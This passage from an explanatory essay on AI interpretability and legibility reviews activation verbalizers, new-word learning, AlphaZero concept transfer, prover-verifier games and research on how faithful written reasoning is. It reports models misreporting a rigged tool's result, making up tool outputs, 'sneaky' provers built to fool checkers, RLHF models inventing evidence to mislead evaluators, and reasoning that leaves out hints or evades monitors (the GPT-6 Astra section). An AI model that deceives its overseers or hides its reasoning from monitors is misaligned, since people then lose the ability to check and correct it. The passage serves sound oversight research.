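Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests to resemble an auditor's questions. They used Qwen3-8B, another small open model. One test covered facts that the model may pick up from a text but can't report: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 ways. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

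This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. It is weaker evidence that the model had already inferred that an essay's author was, say, Japanese. The activations might have encoded only that some articles ("a" or "the") were missing, and the verbalizer might have inferred the rest.

Another test was whether a description could show why the model got a question wrong. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. The mark had misled the model if it chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then tried to tell the two cases apart from a description of the activation at the last mark. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements Bazzani and Mossing tried made much difference. They suspect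 that an activation holds little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the model office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. The descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". In honest conversations, the judge flagged signs of a made-up result only about 1% of the time. But Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare versions of the method, because scores varied too much between training runs.

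All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked during training rose in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, some kept rising and others stayed flat or fell. The verbalizer got worse at describing how the model might have solved a math problem and at revealing when a book was written, even though the reconstructions were still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because a description has limited space, facts that help rebuild the activation may replace facts useful to an auditor.

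Some of the researchers' changes helped. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 training steps, they also had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. The combined system did better on most tests and made noticeably fewer false claims, but this final stage made it less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

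Rewarding truth throughout training worked less well. One text announced an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned a Berkeley student organisation and a club at Loyola Chicago. The supervised one, trained with this reward, avoided mistakes mainly by saying less, describing an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting".

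The judge could check descriptions only against the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward. The judge model also graded the final descriptions, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. An auditor can reasonably expect fewer invented quotations from the improved system, but has no direct evidence that it is more truthful about what the model was trying to do.

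### One description, many descriptions and an intervention

How much a reader can infer from a description depends on the evidence for it. In one of Anthropic's audits, a user asked Opus 4.6 to use a calculator tool to find a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. Some descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and others mentioned deception.

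A single description that mentions deception is a reason to look more closely. Its general theme has a fair chance of being right, at least with a large model like Opus 4.6, but one description isn't enough evidence that the model set out to deceive anyone. A name, number or quotation that appears only once is more likely wrong than right.

Agreement among many descriptions is stronger evidence, especially when they come from different parts of a conversation. In this case, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Another method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported the idea that the model had relied on its own earlier result.

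But descriptions from one verbalizer can agree because they share its biases. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their verbalizer often mentioned "book" whichever secret word a model was hiding. Anyone who looked only at the model whose word was "book" would have been impressed by the agreement. A reader should therefore check that the theme appears less often in comparable conversations where it ought to be absent, as the developers did with ordinary coding conversations.

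An intervention can show that the activation affects what the model does in the way the description predicts. We can reasonably conclude from the experiment with rewarded even numbers, for example, that the activation influenced the model's choice of number. But Šekrst and Geld note that the activation might still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since each would respond to the intervention in the same way.

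They propose a routine check. An auditor edits the part of a description about what the activation does. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score was never evidence for that part, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the model in the direction of that change and checks whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. In the case of the rigged tool, the auditor would edit out the mention of deception and check whether the model then reports that the tool returned 492.

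## Machine concepts for which people have no word

Even a verbalizer that never made anything up could use only the words of its language. If a model groups cases in a way that matches no word, the best description is still an approximation.

### Where paraphrase breaks down

Suppose a language model grades answers to customers' questions, and its owners want to know what determines the grades. They think of three words that might explain the grades and test them on six answers.

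| Answer | Model's mark | Correct | Long | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | yes | yes | yes |
| B | high | yes | no | yes |
| C | high | no | yes | yes |
| D | low | yes | yes | no |
| E | low | no | no | yes |
| F | low | yes | no | yes |

"Correct" matches the model's mark for three answers, while "long" and "friendly" each match it for four. The phrase "friendly, and either correct or long" matches it for five. But the three words don't distinguish B from F, which the model marks differently, so no combination of these words can match all six marks. The owners chose the phrase to fit these answers, and it may do worse on others.

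Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions make communication impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". The table suggests that they concede too much, because a longer description helps only if the available words can tell the cases apart, and here they can't.

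### What makes a new word worth having

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new shared words, or neologisms, some to teach machines human concepts and others to teach people machine concepts.

A useful word, such as "doomscroll", is specific enough to be informative but general enough to use again. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be much use, while "thing" applies to so much that it tells a listener almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar argument against trying to understand a network through a complete map of its parts. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone doesn't explain how the system works.

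A new word should also combine with ordinary ones. If researchers had a word for what a model counts as good, they could ask for an answer that is good in that sense and also short. Finally, the concept should be within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues take this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, turn the idea of reuse into a formula. A new concept π is worth adding for a set of tasks if

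L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

L(π) is the length of the concept's definition. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that anyone can find without the concept, and L′(f) is the length of the shortest one they can find with it. If a definition takes 200 words and saves 15 words in each report that uses it, the total saving exceeds the length of the definition by the fourteenth report. Cao and Yang write about concepts that AI systems might invent, but the same reasoning applies to concepts people might learn. They warn that the benefit may be invisible at first. The value of "entropy", for example, became clear through later theories and technologies that depended on it.

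In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn what Google's Gemma scores as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the best and worst. When they used the word to ask for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This made some sense, because refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest. The word had a modest effect on the scores, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

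### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers added a token to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and initially gave the token the embedding of a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single". Training changed only this new embedding, so the model works as it did before unless someone uses the new word.

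Each training example was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each example also included one answer that had the desired property and one ordinary answer, and training made the model favour the first. The researchers used 2,100 examples for each of seven properties, such as being short, flattering or wrong.

They measured success by how far the new word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

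gap closed = (x − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

Here x is the model's score when the request includes the new word. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of the gap, which corresponds to answers averaging about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, although they hadn't trained it on any definitions. They asked it for synonyms and asked it twelve open questions, such as what characterises answers of this kind. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into an instruction. To check a definition, they used it in the request in place of the new word and measured the gap again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

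| Property of the answer | New word | Condensed definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The condensed definitions worked almost as well as the new words on average, but not for the frequent use of "like", which Gemma had learned without being able to explain it well. The 127% for wrong answers should also be read with caution. That definition included instructions to reply with random characters and to misspell words, among other things. Plug-in evaluation measures how wrong the answers are, so a definition can score well even if it produces a different kind of wrong answer than the new word does.

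In an informal early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 to 4, although the word had come from Gemma. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have a similar effect on machines but people would seem to see no connection between them. The researchers relied on their own judgement for the claim about people, and some readers might guess that a "lack answer" is a meagre one.

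Other odd synonyms may come from the word that training started from. The researchers started the embedding for frequent use of "like" from "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms. The embedding for flattery also started from "single", and Gemma gave "unrivaled" and "unique". Such a synonym can still be useful, since asking for an unrivaled answer made Gemma more flattering and closed 25% of the gap. But these lists could mislead a reader who took them as definitions, because they may reflect the starting word more than the meaning learned in training.

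*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. A new word therefore offers little when English already has the concept.

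When asked to describe its new word for child-friendly answers, Mistral sometimes produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word, which the model had too little practice writing, although they look like words for a concept of its own. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) have since used six kinds of question to train words that the model can also write.

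People already have nearly all the concepts in these experiments, so the definitions are easy to judge, but the harder case of concepts people lack remains open. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to it when they trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, together with words for "short" and "containing numbers". Gemma then produced a more probable answer 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% when the request included five examples instead. A user could ask for this property without being able to say what makes an answer probable.

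### What AlphaZero taught four champions

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Donald Michie set three increasingly demanding standards for machine learning in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform measurably better than they could without its help.

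Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to meet something like this standard in chess. AlphaZero uses a neural network together with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with lines it had considered and rejected, on the assumption that a concept behind the choice would show up more strongly in the chosen line. They looked for a list of numbers v, the concept vector, that satisfied

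v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activation in the chosen line and z⁻ is its activation at the same step of a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), the vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one, so it passes at that step. The method preferred vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. When a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

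The earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the network represents many familiar human concepts. To find unfamiliar ones, Schut and colleagues chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then applied two filters.

The first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that found the right move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Comparison students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

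To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match regardless of how many patterns they used. This second filter removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first, so about 17 of every 1,000 initial candidates would survive both. The novelty filter compares concepts only with how grandmasters play, so an idea that they understand but seldom use could pass.

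Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts and first solved four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They didn't name or explain the concepts, and counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

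| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's move weakened the defences around Black's king, so the detour helped White even though it seems to waste time. White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and gain an advantage. Without the pawn's move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before and two of four afterwards. The player also called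 one idea in AlphaZero's plans "not natural".

All four players improved, but Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept because the sample is so small. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's standard error suggests.

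The human test also had no control group, so we can't tell how much the players would have improved just from practice, or from realising that the puzzles had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they argue that world champions look for surprising moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the student networks did. Under Michie's standard, people must do better with the machine's help than they could without it, so testing for this requires some such comparison.

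If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them without any new words. Schut and colleagues say they could avoid the problem of language because champions are so good at picking up patterns from examples. When they try to describe the concept in the bishop puzzle, they mention exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many chess plans, and they warn that it may miss much of the concept. A player who has learned the concept from examples may be able to use it but have trouble explaining it to a colleague.

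### Learning through conversation

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model takes the initiative in teaching a person about itself through dialogue and keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, names a new concept "super_chess_37", and teaches it through puzzles and questions.

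Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether a person has learned a concept by asking them to predict its value for new examples. Each example is an input and an output, and the score is how often the person's prediction matches the concept's actual value. This resembles tests of simulatability, in which people predict a model's behaviour after reading an explanation.

The owners of the marking model could take this test by talking to the model and then predicting its marks on 60 new answers, half of which get a high mark. They would get about 30 right by guessing. If the new answers are like the first six, they would get about 50 right by using the phrase "friendly, and either correct or long". A score of 58 would suggest that they had learned what separates B from F, even if they couldn't put it into words.

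*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises an objection that a prediction test partly answers, which is that a model's fluent account of itself may not match the computation behind its output. The test doesn't depend on how convincing the account sounds, because the person's predictions are checked against the model's actual behaviour. But the person could still pass by using a different rule that matches the model's concept on the test examples, so the examples need to include cases where likely alternative rules would give different answers.

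The test also requires a way to look up the concept's value. Where there isn't one, Kim and colleagues would measure results, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. They acknowledge that models often can't correctly explain their behavior, just as native speakers can seldom state the rules of their grammar, and that experiments are hard to repeat because every conversation takes a different course. A deceptive model could also leave out what matters most, so they recommend other methods when the stakes are high. The paper is a proposal and reports no study with people.

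### How much people could learn

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that people who don't learn a machine's concepts have to take its discoveries on authority. Some evidence from Go suggests that people can learn such concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. They improved without anyone extracting concepts from a network, although some of the improvement may have come from copying good moves rather than learning concepts.

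One objection is that there are too many concepts to learn. A sparse autoencoder can list about 262,000 features for a single layer of a language model. Even at an hour each, learning them all would take 30 years of studying around the clock. Many features will match concepts people already have, but someone has to find out which ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) notes a similar limit for AI agents that run experiments on a concept before naming it. The method takes too many resources to use on thousands of concepts, but it is practical once they have been narrowed down to a handful.

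People would therefore have to be selective, as Schut and colleagues were when they discarded over 98% of their candidate concepts. People could also divide the concepts among themselves, since a radiologist and a chess player don't need the same ones. Cao and Yang's formula gives a reason to start with concepts that people would use often, but it can't identify those whose value will become clear only later.

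Some concepts may be too large for people to grasp. If a network recognises something by adding up thousands of faint differences, a new word for the sum wouldn't help anyone recognise it. Hewitt and colleagues, in their original argument for new words, doubt that people will ever be able to reason about certain inputs that confuse machines, such as a meaningless word that completely changes a model's response. The chess study can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers looked only for concepts that a vector of mostly zeros could represent and kept only those that another network could learn.

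It is also unclear who can learn what. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts. But in the retina experiment, people with no medical experience of retinas learned to tell male eyes from female ones as well as ophthalmologists did. This may be because the retina training used features anyone can see, such as longer blood vessels, whereas a player must know what AlphaZero's plans sacrifice to make sense of them. There is little research to draw on, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

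Learning seems best suited to concepts that people will use for years, because they can spread the effort over many cases and correct their mistakes. It is less suited to checking a single plan. An engineer who has until Friday to approve an AI's design for a bridge may not have time to learn the concept behind it. She would have to ask about consequences she already understands, such as whether the bridge will withstand a storm.

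## Answers, reasoning and proofs that people can follow

The engineer who has to approve a bridge by Friday wouldn't need to understand the AI's concepts if it gave her a calculation she could check. The calculation would have to convince her if, and only if, the bridge will stand, but it wouldn't have to describe how the AI arrived at the design.

### Correct, checkable and understood

An AI system can give a correct answer with working that nobody can check in reasonable time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model began to write longer solutions that solved each problem in several ways and were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

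People can also check an argument without understanding why its conclusion is true. For example, a reader can confirm every step of the following proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and still not see why odd numbers should produce squares. The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1². If it holds for some n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1.

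A picture shows why the first n odd numbers add up to n². You enlarge a square with n dots on each side by adding n dots along each of two edges and one in the corner, which is 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can work out that 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 15 is an 8-by-8 square with a 3-by-3 square removed, or 55, even though that sum doesn't appear in the proof.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader tell whether a model's answer is right, from explainability, which concerns how the model reached that answer, right or wrong. A legible proof may therefore not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a faithful account of the model's computation may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

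### Testing whether people understand

Suppose a bank's model decides who gets a loan and gives a reason for each decision, such as "income too low". To test simulatability, researchers show a loan officer some decisions with their reasons, then ask her to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. In counterfactual prediction, they change one fact about an applicant she has already seen, perhaps raising his income from £20,000 to £25,000, and ask whether the model would now approve him. To answer, she has to know which facts affect the model's decision, so she can't rely on a general resemblance to earlier cases.

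The officer could do well on both tests even if the model's decisions were terrible, since she only has to predict them. Tests of error detection ask her to tell right decisions from wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong decisions that she accepts. In this invented example, the model makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
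| Right decisions she accepts | 70 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong decisions she accepts | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Her judgements that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 100% |

The explanations have persuaded her to accept everything, and a researcher who measured only her overall accuracy would see no change.

These tests also need a comparison group that sees no explanations, because an experienced officer can guess many decisions without help. The chess study, which in effect tested simulatability, had no such group.

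### A strong writer and a weak checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a model more accurate while keeping its solutions legible. They set up a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute.

The game aims for completeness, which means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. It also aims for soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. No neural network achieves either perfectly, so the researchers settled for approximations.

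Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns them for convincing solutions that are wrong.

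The next verifier trains on the latest sneaky solutions too, so the prover has to find new tricks.

To calculate the reward, the researchers took the verifier's score for a solution and subtracted the average score of several solutions to the same problem. Call the result V′. A solution with V′ above zero earns V′ if it fits the prover's role and −V′ if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. Here are four solutions whose average score is 2:

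| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| B (wrong) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C (correct) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D (wrong) | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct but unconvincing, so even a helpful prover gets a penalty for it. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, and the training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, which would let the verifier spot sneaky solutions without learning anything about mathematics.

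OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the prover multiplied 5 by 9 and wrote 36. By the third round its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, an error a hurried reader could easily miss, and so got 75 for her father's age.

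Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model rewarded only for right answers as on solutions from less heavily trained models. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from after several rounds of the game about as accurately as the original model's. They also seemed to find the sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

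The helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the legibility tax.

The researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also helped people, and the effect depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A prover that closely resembles its verifier may anticipate the verifier's mistakes, which would make it hard for the verifier to improve.

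The method also needs problems with known answers, because the researchers have to know which solutions to reward. School mathematics has plenty of these, but the vault's owner doesn't know which of the plans she can't understand would protect the diamond. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would write legibly about others, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test this. They also point out that some conclusions are hard to justify in words. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could write down an argument that it is hers.

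### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The legibility tax might be avoidable if one model solves the problem with no pressure to be legible and another is trained to write up the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, partly because they worried that pressure on a model's own reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a pair from Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They first trained a solver to get right answers, then a translator to turn its solutions into text that a smaller verifier could check. The translator also played a "sneaky" role, in which it argued for wrong answers.

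The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translator's versions of its solutions got 56.9%. A prover that had to solve and explain at once, trained much as in the original game, got 22.3%. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two tasks, because that prover had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, whereas the translator worked from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. They noticed that the write-ups became shorter and better organised, but didn't test them on people.

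Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which theirs did 99.8% of the time. That is a weaker requirement than matching what the solver computed. Suppose the solver gets 45 for the age of Shawna's father from a similar problem it has memorized, and the translator writes out two multiplications. A reader can be sure of the 45 but has learned nothing about how the solver works. This hardly matters for one homework problem, but it does for a hospital that has checked one diagnosis and is deciding whether to trust the same model with the next patient.

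### When approval is the reward

Developers more often reward a model for answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers more accurate or only more convincing.

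They used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of careful reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged a model's outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each output. They earned more for correct judgements.

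Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with ratings specific to the task and once with general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, general ratings | Programming |
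|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The outputs themselves were barely more correct than before. With the task-specific ratings, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

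The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and was less likely to contradict itself within an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

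A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how the models had been trained. They report that the code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model that predicted the ratings didn't see the story at all, so, like the English readers who had to mark translations from Klingon, it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

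Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general ratings, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the predicted ratings no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the other two models. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

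The original study is still good evidence that careful people accept many more wrong answers once a model has learned to argue without knowing the facts. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because a model that can see the story can earn approval by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The incentive should be greatest when neither the model nor its judges can find out the answer, and judges won't be able to find out the answers to many of the questions people most want to ask an advanced system.

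### Written reasoning as a translation

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a translation of what the model computed only if people can follow it and the answer depends on it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

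CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and at most 1 when expressed in bits. Suppose a model ends up 90% sure of its answer. If it was just as sure from the beginning, CIR is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 10% for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, each token in the first half contributes 0.53, and CIR is about 0.27.

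For the second measure, sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as clear enough to stand alone. Yu and colleagues point out that this test is lenient, because reasoning that skips important steps can still pass.

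They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the answer was already determined before the model wrote anything. For puzzles where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

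So a model's reasoning may be a better guide to its answer when the model needs the reasoning to get there. When the question is easy, the reasoning may not have contributed to the answer. This problem seems fixable, at least in small models. A short period of training on good worked examples improved both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, which didn't reduce accuracy. The verifier was always a language model, so we don't yet know whether people would find the improved reasoning easier to follow.

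Larger models have similar faults. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems' decisions easier to audit, cites earlier findings that written reasoning can misrepresent what led to an answer. It also cites experiments in which models used a hint to find the answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than half the time. Their reasoning could be readable and still omit a step that led to the answer. Activation verbalizers have also found themes in a model's activations that were absent from its written reasoning.

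Developers can usefully check even incomplete reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes the more detailed system card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

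OpenAI found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, which may partly explain the result, since Astra would have had less misbehaviour to reveal. It can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's monitors also missed some misbehaviour in tests where the company had told the model to misbehave. Most of the evidence comes from these tests, so it shows what the model can do when told to, not how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit models without depending on their written reasoning.

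Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can pass activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily worried about its effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable enough to monitor.

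### Proofs that a machine has checked

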